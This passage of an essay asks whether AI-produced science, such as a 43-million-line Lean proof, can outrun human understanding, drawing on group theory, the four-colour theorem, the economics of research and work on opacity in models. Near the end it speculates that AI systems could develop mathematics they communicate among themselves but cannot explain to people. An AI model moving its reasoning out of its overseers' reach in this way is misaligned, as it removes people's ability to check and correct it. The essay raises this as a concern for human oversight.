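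The computer check went much faster. In September 2026 the journalist Han Yangmei reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to check four major theorems on the way to the classification. One team member said a check of the whole proof was still a very long way off. Less than eight weeks later Axiom, an AI mathematics company, released one. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents had produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean, nearly 2,900 for every page of the original proof.

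The agents followed the original proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument for one of its components, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu traces the problem to a 1986 paper by John Walter, in which a key claim is false for one group. Axiom worked on the repair with Lyons and Solomon, two of the mathematicians who knew the subject best, and it builds on a theory Solomon developed in 1976. The faulty argument had been in print for forty years, in a proof that specialists accepted.

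Axiom's proof largely removes the need to rely on ageing experts to confirm that the theorem is correct. But nobody will learn group theory from 43 million lines of code, so the proof does little to address the worry about understanding.

On Boyd's account, the community understands the classification to some degree, provided that living specialists cover the parts and work together. Khalifa and Goldberg would look for an individual who understands it. Nobody seems to have the whole proof in mind in full detail, but Khalifa and Goldberg allow for degrees of understanding, and someone who can explain the overall plan and what each part contributes understands a good deal. Either way, I would count a long result as understood only if each part has at least one living person who can explain it and some people can also explain how the parts fit together. By that standard, the classification is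 barely understood for now, and a proof that no person can explain even in part is not understood.

### Whether a machine's understanding would count

Scientists already depend on AI systems as well as on colleagues, and philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds of dependence are the same. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the common view that scientists who can't check each other's work need to trust each other, and that trust makes sense only towards someone who can answer for their actions. An opaque AI model can't answer for its actions, and no person knows everything it learned in training. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that AlphaFold2 is a counterexample, because researchers can rely on its predictions without that kind of trust once they have established that it is reliable.

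Heidari and Mohseni answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge but leaves a gap in the community's understanding. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) supports the claim about knowledge. It argues that AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge despite their opacity, using Alexander Bird's account, which does not tie scientific knowledge to individuals. Ortmann can therefore be right about knowledge even if AlphaFold's users do not understand why a protein folds as it does.

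The gap might look smaller if the AI system itself understood. Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles that AI can play in scientific understanding. It can be an instrument that reveals what people could not otherwise observe, as a microscope does. It can be a source of inspiration, for example by producing a surprising solution whose underlying idea people then work out. In both roles, people do the understanding. The third role, which Krenn and colleagues treat as a future possibility, is an agent that understands for itself.

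They propose testing whether such an agent can pass its understanding on to a human. A teacher, either a person or an AI system, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as having understood the theory.

This test detects only understanding that people can come to share. Once a system has passed, at least one human understands the theory too. A system whose explanation no student could follow would fail, however good the explanation was. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Xeno-Interpretability* that this could happen if language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, though they leave open whether any model does.

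Barman and colleagues propose a benchmark that treats understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks, in people and machines alike. The easiest questions require relevant information, harder ones require an explanation, and the hardest require saying what would happen if circumstances were different. A machine could do well on all of them without teaching anyone anything, but somebody has to mark the answers. If no person understood the subject, examiners could still check many of the what-if answers by experiment or proof, but they would struggle to judge the explanations.

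### AI systems as members of the scientific community

If an AI system passed such tests, there would be a case for counting it as a member of the scientific community. The community already includes people who can't follow most of each other's work but who contribute to the community's understanding by generating, explaining and criticising claims. If an AI system does the same, it seems arbitrary to exclude its understanding. A proof that only AI systems could explain would then count as understood, and science could go far beyond human comprehension without losing any understanding.

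Heidari and Mohseni reply that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. Human understanding lets a society explain and predict the world it acts in, and contest claims about that world. If an AI system understood the world and no person did, people might be able to control nature but could not contest what the system told them.

Their reply does not depend on excluding AI systems from the community. Communities decide who belongs and whom to hold responsible, and they have changed their minds about both before. At present, colleagues can't sanction an AI system as they would a member, and the system stakes no reputation on its claims, although people can hold its developers to account. Even if this changed, any understanding that an AI system couldn't pass on to people would add nothing to human understanding. Boyd's bodybuilder example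 similarly suggests that if the AI system could do all the work alone and its human colleagues merely relied on it, the group as a whole would have no grasp of the result.

Part of this reply is true by definition, since an AI system's private understanding is not human understanding. Someone who values understanding wherever it occurs could reject the premise that science should serve only human ends. Heidari and Mohseni explicitly set aside the question of whether future AI systems could have goals that science ought to serve too.

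They also give a practical reason, which is harder to dismiss. People need to understand enough to check AI systems until they can confirm the systems' reliability and aims without relying on AI. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would be somewhat weaker if someone verifiably solved the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think two other reasons would remain just as strong: understanding is valuable in itself, and a society can't decide its own course without understanding what it is doing.

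The simplification argument is about what people will understand, so counting AI systems as part of the community that understands a theory does not help its defenders. An AI system that could teach people would help them a great deal. If one could explain the classification of finite simple groups to a graduate student as well as Lyons or Solomon can, human understanding of the proof would no longer depend on how many of its specialists were still alive.

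## Whether a field can accumulate more than people can learn

Specialists have been rewriting the proof of the classification of finite simple groups for more than four decades, and they haven't finished. Premise 4 of the simplification argument requires whole fields to do this kind of work as fast as new results appear. Long before AI produced any proofs, economists were studying the related possibility that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute anything new.

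### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones modelled how newcomers respond to this. Before starting work, a newcomer chooses how long to study and how much of the field to cover. Study takes longer when the area is wider or when there is more to learn before reaching its frontier. Each extra year of study costs a year of research income, but broader expertise lets the newcomer carry out more ideas alone, without coordinating a team. The newcomer stops studying when another year would cost more than it would bring in.

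Suppose a whole field takes 40 years to learn (the numbers here are invented). A newcomer who studies for eight years learns a fifth of it, so a project that draws on the whole field needs at least five people. A generation later, the field takes 80 years to learn. Learning a fifth would now take 16 years, which is too much of a career, so the newcomer studies for ten years and learns an eighth. The same kind of project now needs at least eight people.

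Jones found these changes in data on US inventors. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. They became less likely to switch technological fields from one patent to the next, and the average team grew by about 17 percent per decade. In deeper areas of knowledge, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they were hardly any older when they first patented. The model can explain why their ages differed so little. If a deep field demanded many more years of study for the same income, newcomers would avoid it, so those who enter it specialise more narrowly instead.

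A shortage of jobs for young researchers, for example, could also delay a first patent, but it would not explain why specialisation and teamwork increase with the depth of the field. Jones's explanation is therefore more convincing for all these facts together than for age at first patent alone.

A community whose members have narrower expertise doesn't necessarily understand less, since specialists can share the understanding of a large result. But if ten years of study cover only an eighth of a field, covering all of it takes at least eight specialists, and somebody has to know how the eight parts fit together. If the material keeps growing, so must the number of specialists, unless someone makes the material quicker to learn.

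### Whether research is getting harder

A heavier burden should make each researcher less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. For decades, the density of computer chips doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this definition each one is less than an eighteenth as productive. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at about 6.8 percent a year.

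Whether researchers have become less productive depends on how productivity is defined. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that there is no reason to expect constant exponential growth. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense as they were, so one more doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first one did. Measured by density added, each researcher has become far more productive. Even by Bloom and colleagues' measure, the decline could have happened because people found the easiest improvements first, not because newcomers had too much to learn.

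In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a different kind of slowdown. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that both were becoming less disruptive, meaning less likely to turn a field in a new direction (University of Minnesota, *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*). Their score for a paper is (i − j)/(i + j + k), where i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If i is 6 and j and k are both 2, the score is 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper has made the earlier work unnecessary.

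Now suppose the database has lost this paper's list of references. All eight papers that cite it then seem to cite it alone, so its score rises to 8/8 = 1. In August 2026 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Nature* that such errors had produced much of the decline. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the original data included around 970,000 papers with a score of 1, most of them without recorded references. When the critics checked a hundred, 93 did have references. The errors were more common among older papers, which made early science look more disruptive than it was. Holst's university, VUB, reports that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected, though its researchers don't conclude that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

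Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They used the critics' preferred dataset, left out every paper without recorded references, and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, adds that about a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are items such as editorials and obituaries.

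Correcting the references would not settle the dispute. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) raises the problem that papers now cite more earlier work, which tends to lower their disruption scores even if they are no less original. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the measure altogether. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980.

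Even the original study found less of a decline than its title suggests. The disruptive share of the literature fell, but the absolute amount of disruptive work stayed about constant (Science Media Centre Spain, 2023). If that is right, the number of ideas that everyone in a field has to learn may be growing much more slowly than the number of papers.

### Why the burden need not follow the volume

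Simplification can reduce what a newcomer has to learn to reach the frontier of a field, even while the literature grows. Medieval algebra books treated x² + 10x = 39 and x² + 21 = 10x as different types of equation, each with its own method, because they did not use negative numbers. A pupil who accepts negative numbers can solve both with one formula, along with every other equation of this kind. The pupil therefore has less to memorise, although the number of solved problems has grown enormously.

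In the invented field above, a rewriting that cut the material from 80 years of study to 40 would let newcomers go back to eight years of study and teams of five. Nobody would have to throw away any results. Some would become special cases that people could derive when needed, and others would stay in the archive for the few who wanted them.

Jones's figures already include the effect of any simplification that took place among US inventors. Their training still lengthened and their expertise still narrowed, so simplification did not fully offset the growth of knowledge. It might still do so in the future, especially if AI systems help with the rewriting. But premise 4 needs more support than examples of successful simplification, because the burden can keep growing despite those successes.

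### A backlog model

Let a be the number of results a field verifies each year, and d the number its members come to understand. As long as a is larger than d, the backlog of results not yet understood grows by a − d each year. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the field starts with no backlog.

| Scenario | Verified per year (a) | Absorbed per year (d) | Backlog after ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
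| Before AI | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| AI triples production only | 3,000 | 900 | 21,000 |
| AI triples production and absorption | 3,000 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| AI triples production and quadruples the capacity to absorb | 3,000 | up to 3,600 | 0 |

If AI triples only a, the backlog grows 21 times as fast as before, even though people still understand as many new results each year. Tripling both a and d keeps the understood share at 90 percent, but the backlog grows three times as fast because the gap between a and d also triples. To keep the backlog growing at its original rate, the field would have to absorb 2,900 results a year.

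Premise 4 requires the case in the last row. Timing also matters, because AI might speed up production years before it speeds up absorption. A field that spent ten years in the second row and then moved to the fourth could absorb 600 more results a year than it produced, and would take 35 years to clear its backlog of 21,000.

Distillation can raise d without anyone studying longer. If one new theory makes a hundred results easy to derive, a person who learns it may absorb all hundred in the time two or three used to take.

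The table assumes that people can learn results in any order. Suppose instead that each result builds on the one before, and that AI adds ten a year while people learn four. After five years there are 50 results and people have reached the 20th, which AI produced at the end of year two, so they are three years behind. After ten years they have reached the 40th and are six years behind. They can't skip to the newest result, because the reasons for it lie partly in earlier results they haven't learned. They can still cite and rely on it, but then further work builds on a result nobody understands.

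A theory that covered the first 40 results and took only as long to learn as four of them would let a newcomer master that material in one year instead of ten. Real fields lie somewhere between a set of independent results and a single chain, and the closer a field is to the chain, the harder premise 4 is to satisfy.

### Production and reviewing under AI

Nobody measures a and d directly, but there are good figures for papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second about two. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, but it still received 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint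 server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI contributes to researchers' output, using 2.1 million papers posted to three preprint sites between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers used word patterns in abstracts to detect when an author started writing with a language model, then compared the change in that author's output with the change for similar authors who had not started. Output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60 percent on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences. The detection is imperfect, and authors may have adopted the tools just as they were about to publish more anyway. On the other hand, the data predate today's much more capable systems.

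The number of reviewers has not grown at the same rate. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. Together, these changes leave the number of accepted invitations about the same, so reviewers may be doing as much as ever while journals receive far more papers. Elsevier, for instance, received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025.

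In Achim's model, this could reduce the amount of verified knowledge. An editor can't directly observe how good a researcher is, but ambitious papers used to be hard to produce, so weaker researchers seldom imitated them. When AI makes such papers easier to produce, the editor can demand even more ambitious ones, which take longer to review, or stop trying to tell researchers apart. Either way, more reviewing time goes to weak work. Reviewers then volunteer less time, because the amount they offer depends on how much they expect to contribute to science. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce stops adding to verified knowledge and may reduce it. If editors could observe how good researchers are, easier production would not reduce either verified knowledge or reviewing time.

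Real editors reject some of the extra papers quickly. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42 percent after the release of ChatGPT. Much of the increase came from papers with a lot of AI-generated text, and *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) notes that editors were much more likely to reject those without sending them to reviewers. Extra submissions can therefore take up a field's attention without adding much to a, the number of verified results.

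In computer-checked mathematics, a program can verify a proof without using any reviewer's time, so a field can grow as fast as AI can find proofs. OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, and a mathematician who studied one a week would need more than seven years to get through them.

AI can also help reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a large randomised study at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, where feedback from language models made people's reviews more informative. But AI can replace human readers too. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a report that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews for a major AI conference. Such reviews might catch errors, but they add nothing to d unless somebody learns from them.

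### Narrower topics and wider reading

If AI leads scientists to work on the same few topics, the number of papers exaggerates how much there is to learn. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise the papers that used AI, 0.75 percent of the total. They used another model to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. Samples of AI papers were 4.63 percent less spread out than samples of other papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not.

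The 4.63 percent is a difference between two kinds of paper, so it doesn't show that any science as a whole has narrowed. Most of the AI papers also predate language models, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. They found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, but that may simply be because the methods work there.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added an AI chat tool to its Bing search engine, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened more books and less-cited papers, compared with people who came through Google. Authors who adopted language models also cited more books and slightly newer work. These results are compatible with the earlier findings, even though they seem to suggest the opposite, because a scientist can read widely and still choose a problem with plenty of data.

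A less prominent result from Hao and colleagues may matter more for distillation. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22 percent less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Overlapping results should be easy to combine into one theory, but only if somebody notices that they overlap.

AI may also affect who is available to do this later. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. Jeannot fears that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will train fewer students. Output would rise at first, but d would eventually fall as trained scientists retired. The team figures are consistent with that fear, but the same number of juniors could also be spread over more projects.

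### Choosing what to absorb

Results differ so much in importance that a field's choice of which results to study can matter more than the size of its backlog. Hao and colleagues found that the top 22 percent of AI papers receive 80 percent of the citations to AI papers. If a field can absorb only 22 percent of its papers and picks them at random, they will account for about 22 percent of the citations. Doubling its capacity would raise this to about 44 percent, while picking the most cited papers would raise it to 80 percent with no extra capacity.

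Citations are only a rough guide to what other work depends on, and they arrive after people have to choose what to learn. In the chain of results, people have to start with the result the others build on, or with a theory that lets them bypass it, rather than with the most famous result.

Some old signs of quality are becoming less useful for making this choice. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among papers written with language models. They warn that editors may fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, in which case important results from unknown researchers would be more likely to stay in the backlog.

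Authors could do some of the choosing, since they often know which of their papers are best. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* examines whether a limit on submissions makes them submit only those. It finds that, under certain conditions, a limit raises the average value of the papers reviewers see by more than a submission fee would. A fee can also stop some authors from submitting at all.

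The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit ties how much science enters the record to how much time its volunteers have, even though science now moves faster. This is a good argument against keeping sound results out of the archive. It applies much less to choosing what people study, because a result that nobody reads this year can still be in the archive when somebody needs it.

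## Results that are too long, too opaque or foreign to human concepts

Choosing more carefully what to read doesn't help if no reader could take in the result. Its proof might be far too long, in which case someone has to shorten it. It might come from a process whose workings nobody knows, and then someone has to look inside the process or justify its output separately. Or it might depend on a category for which people have no concept, so they have to be taught one. Some philosophers believe there are also truths that people could never understand, because the human mind can't form the ideas they require.

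### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is the best-known example of a theorem whose proofs are all too long to read, but the strategy behind them is much easier to follow. As Wilson explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016), it starts by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour and picking one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for every smaller map. Mathematicians look for an "unavoidable" list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, which means that every map contains at least one of them. A configuration is "reducible" if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to cover it, perhaps after some recolouring. If every configuration on an unavoidable list is reducible, the supposed map can't exist, because it would contain one of them and four colours would therefore be enough for it.

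In 1879 Alfred Kempe tried this with a short list: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Two or three neighbours always leave a colour free. Four neighbours might be red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around the country. Kempe followed the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it frees red. If it does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chain that starts at the green neighbour frees green. For five neighbours Kempe made two swaps at once, but eleven years later Percy Heawood noticed that one swap can stop the other from working.

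The successful proofs keep Kempe's strategy but replace the five-sided country with many larger configurations. To show that a list of configurations is unavoidable, they use discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch invented. For example, discharging shows that every map contains either a country with fewer than five borders or a five-sided country that touches another five-sided country or a six-sided one. Suppose a map contained neither. Each country with k borders gets a charge of 6 − k, and Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12. Each five-sided country then gives a fifth of its charge to each neighbour, which leaves the five-sided and six-sided countries at 0. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need six five-sided neighbours to end up positive, but then two of those would touch each other. Larger countries start too low to become positive. No country ends up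 with a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

A reader can follow that argument in a few minutes, but reducibility takes longer. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries is reducible. The six countries around it can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 do so after some colours are swapped. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 such colourings.

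Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed such a list in 1976. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) counts 1,936 configurations in it, which Appel and Haken later cut to 1,482. Their computers ran for about 1,200 hours. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, quotes their description of the part meant for human readers, which had 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. They admitted that few mathematicians had read it in any detail. The most thorough check Thomas knew of was a master's thesis, which covered about 40 percent of one part after a year of work.

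Robin Thomas and three colleagues tried to verify the proof, soon gave up and wrote their own. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) announced it as simpler in several respects but still dependent on a computer, and the full proof appeared in 1997. It needs 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charges, compared with Appel and Haken's 487 rules. A standard computer of the time could check it in a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians accepted this version immediately. The argument about what kind of proof it was continued, and *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) still described the problem as controversial.

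The computer programs themselves could have contained mistakes that running them again would not have revealed. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, describes how a project that began in 2000 dealt with this using Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The project first proved part of the 1997 code correct. But the statement of what the code should do could also have been wrong, so the project went on to formalise the whole theorem, and finished in 2005. Of the 633 configurations, 137 have a ring of 14 countries, and each of these involves about 20 million cases. That is too many to write out, so the formal proof establishes once that a checking procedure is correct, and Coq then runs the procedure on each configuration.

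Gonthier found that this work also improved understanding. Spelling out every step led to a new definition, without geometry, of what it means for a map to lie flat, and he thinks formal proof can force people to see why an argument works. The new ideas clarified the setting of the proof, but the proof still relied on the 633 configurations.

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof with more than 8,200 configurations. It is longer than earlier proofs partly because it proves more. Earlier proofs guarantee one place where a map can be simplified, while this one guarantees many separate places, which a computer can handle together. This reduces the number of steps needed to colour a map of n countries from roughly n² to roughly n log n. For a million countries, the number falls from a trillion to about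 20 million, ignoring constant factors. The proof must cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which a program sorts into manageable groups. Inoue and colleagues remark that no human needs to look at the configurations.

Half a century of work has produced a shorter list, a more reliable check and a faster way to colour maps, but every correct proof still needs a computer. Carsten Thomassen, one of the mathematicians behind the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would never stop thinking about a proof that doesn't need one.

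Mathematicians do fairly well here on the four abilities of someone who understands a result. They can explain the strategy, adapt it to maps on other surfaces and say exactly where Kempe's version fails. But they can't explain why the search for a reducible list succeeds with four colours, except by pointing to a list for which it does. Thomas wrote in 1998 that the result was "not yet fully understood". The theorem is a reason for caution about the simplification argument, but refuting the argument's first premise would take a substantial body of such results.

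### Surveyability

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's proof meant changing what mathematicians count as a proof. Proofs had always been convincing, open to formalisation and surveyable, meaning that a person could read and check the whole proof. Nobody had surveyed the part showing that the configurations are reducible. Mathematicians believed it because of a computer's output, which Tymoczko compared to relying on an experiment. He concluded that if the four-colour theorem is a theorem, some mathematical knowledge rests on empirical evidence about how machines behave.

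Tymoczko also imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. At first Simon gives ordinary proofs, but later he announces results too difficult to prove to anyone else, and the Martians start accepting "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko asked what makes an appeal to a computer any better.

One answer is that people know much more about the computer than about Simon, whom they can't check in the same way. They can read the computer's program, run a different program on different hardware and compare the results, as some of Thomas's students did for the 1997 proof.

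Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability had never been part of what makes something a proof. In his view, people survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, and a computer gives them another way to check. In the same year Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker questioned whether relying on empirical assumptions was new, since mathematicians who do a long calculation by hand also assume that they made no slips. Secco and Pereira (2017) argued that some of the alleged problems disappear once Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments is properly applied.

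Teller's reply seems right about verification, and the formal check strengthened it. Zach (2005) mentioned Tymoczko's paper when reporting that check in *Four Color Theorem Verified in Coq*. Anyone who now doubts the theorem has to doubt either a small proof-checking program that people have tested on many other proofs, or the theorem's formal statement, which is short enough to read.

But Thurston thought people also wanted to understand the proof, and a computer check doesn't give them that. Mathematicians don't always need to read every case to understand a proof, though. Inoue and colleagues say they use a computer when the code for a case analysis is easier to understand than the same analysis by hand. A mathematician who understands the code knows what all the cases have in common and how the program handles them. But the code doesn't give any reason to expect every case to work out.

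An extreme example is a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

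The possible half is easy to verify because anyone can test a published colouring. For the impossible half, they had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings of 7,825 numbers, a count with 2,356 digits. Their program split the problem into about a million smaller ones and gave each to a solver. The solver rules out huge families of colourings at a time by deriving contradictions from a few choices. The calculation took 800 processors about two days, and the proof filled 200 terabytes. If each byte were a printed character, a person reading 1,500 characters a minute without sleep would need about 250,000 years to read it. Other researchers later confirmed the result using a checker they had proved correct in Coq. In a separate project, Heule produced a proof ten times as large.

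Nothing in the 200 terabytes explains why the limit is 7,825 instead of 7,000. There may be no deeper reason than that the constraints happen to become too many at that point. Readers would probably understand more by asking why there has to be a limit at all, and a proof of that might be short. So when a proof is too long, the solution is sometimes a shorter proof of the same statement and sometimes a better proof of a more general one, although there are mathematical limits to how short proofs can be.

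### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined epistemic opacity with computer simulations in mind, but the definition also applies to proofs and trained models. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know every part of it that is relevant to knowing its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those parts.

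By this definition, a process can be opaque merely because nobody has read it. One part of the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem consists of about 13,000 lines in a formal language. Thomas writes that a human can check each line, but that checking all of them would take more persistence than the proof's authors had. At five minutes a line, one person would need about 27 working weeks, which is tedious but feasible, and a small team could share the work. Each step of the 200-terabyte proof is elementary, but the whole is essentially opaque to any individual because nobody lives long enough to read it.

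A trained model's calculation may be short enough to follow and still not explain why the predicted event happens. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would follow large earthquakes. It had 13,451 parameters, so a patient person could work out one of its predictions by hand in a couple of weeks. They would then know how the numbers produced the prediction, but not what about the rocks made an aftershock likely there. The researchers learned more by comparing the network's predictions with quantities that geophysicists already used, and found that a few measures of stress gave nearly the same pattern. A year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a two-parameter formula, so most of the opacity had come from the choice to use a neural network.

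Such a formula won't always exist. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that the most successful AI systems in physics have moved away from explicit equations. Earlier programs searched for formulas that fitted the data. Newer ones, such as the weather model GraphCast, learn to predict directly without representing the laws of fluid motion, and are often more accurate than traditional simulations. Shalyt and colleagues compare them to ancient astronomical devices that predicted eclipses without any theory of gravity.

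Eamon Duede argues that philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook how scientists use neural networks. Scientists often get an idea from a network and then justify it by other means. If mathematicians train a network to look for a relationship between two properties of knots, and then prove the relationship it finds, their theorem depends on the proof. They don't need to trust the network, just as chemists don't need to trust the dream that is supposed to have given August Kekulé the structure of benzene.

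This works well when people can check the output independently. It works less well for a forecast of tomorrow's weather, which they can check directly only by waiting. Until then they have to rely on the model's past record, which is a good reason to trust the forecast on an ordinary day but a weaker one when conditions are unlike any in the data.

Even an independent justification may not explain a result. The diabetes drug metformin, Carter's example in *The Legibility Problem*, has helped millions of people, but researchers still don't fully know how it works. Clinical trials justify its use without explaining its effects, whereas a readable proof usually explains something about why a result is true. Duede's reply shows how an opaque model can help produce verified results. Whether people also understand those results depends on the kind of justification they find.

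Without an explanation, scientists also have less to revise when a prediction fails. Shalyt and colleagues cite the philosopher Mario Bunge's complaint that a theory offers no ideas to question or refute if it only connects inputs to outputs. A failed prediction can force physicists to give up a principle, but if the prediction came from a black-box model, they can only retrain the model.

### Concepts with no human counterpart

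A model might also sort the world into categories that people don't have. Differences between human languages are a mild version of this. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, while English uses "blue" for both. An English speaker can see the difference and learn the words in a minute, so the concept is readily available even though the word is missing.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a stronger case, in which part of a language model becomes active for a deceptive promise in a conversation, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes what a computer program returns. A person would guess that this part stands for a broken expectation. But suppose it stays inactive for many other broken expectations, and every more precise description also fails on new examples. People could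 then locate the distinction the model uses without being able to put it into words.

Researchers could still study a concept in a model that they can't describe in human terms. They could record which inputs activate it, strengthen or suppress it, and measure how the model's output changes. Pierucci and colleagues call this identifying a representation, as opposed to interpreting it. A representation would be a good candidate for a foreign concept if it appeared reliably and affected what the model does, but every attempt at a stable description in human terms failed.

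Their mathematical argument for taking seriously the possibility of foreign concepts relies on counting. Any set of a model's internal states defines a property, namely belonging to that set. A system with only 300 possible states has 2³⁰⁰ such properties, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and people could never describe more than a tiny fraction of them. But Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of these sets are arbitrary and useless to a model, so the count shows only that foreign concepts could exist.

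So far, the concepts that researchers find inside models mostly look familiar. This is weaker evidence against foreign concepts than it seems, because researchers usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or sentiment, and search for the part of the model that corresponds to it. This method would miss foreign concepts even if there were many. But language models learn mainly from human writing, so much of what they represent should be familiar anyway. Foreign concepts seem more likely in a model trained on raw measurements of proteins or the atmosphere.

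People might still learn a foreign concept if one did turn up. Nobody in 1700 had the modern concept of entropy, and shortening a thermodynamics textbook would not have made it clear to a reader who lacked that concept. Physics students now learn the concept in a few weeks through definitions, examples and exercises. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters some ideas that they extracted from the program AlphaZero. Carter proposes building AI systems to explain discoveries instead of making them, which would be the natural remedy here.

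Shalyt and colleagues suggest that this remedy might fail, because AI systems could develop a kind of mathematics that they can communicate to one another but can't explain to people. People would then struggle even to recognise an important discovery, though they might notice that the new mathematics let the systems summarise many facts unusually briefly. This is speculation, but it would become a serious obstacle if there were reason to think that some concepts are impossible for people to learn.

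### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn claims to have such a reason. In 1989 he called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to understand that theory. Noam Chomsky had already distinguished problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond their abilities. Their combined argument has three premises.

1. The human mind is a biological system with a definite structure.
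2. Any structure that enables a mind to form some ideas prevents it from forming others.
3. Nothing guarantees that the ideas people can form include all the ones needed to explain the world.

They therefore think some truths are probably beyond human understanding, just as algebra is beyond a dog's. If so, an AI system with a different structure might understand some of them, but no amount of distillation would make them understandable to us.

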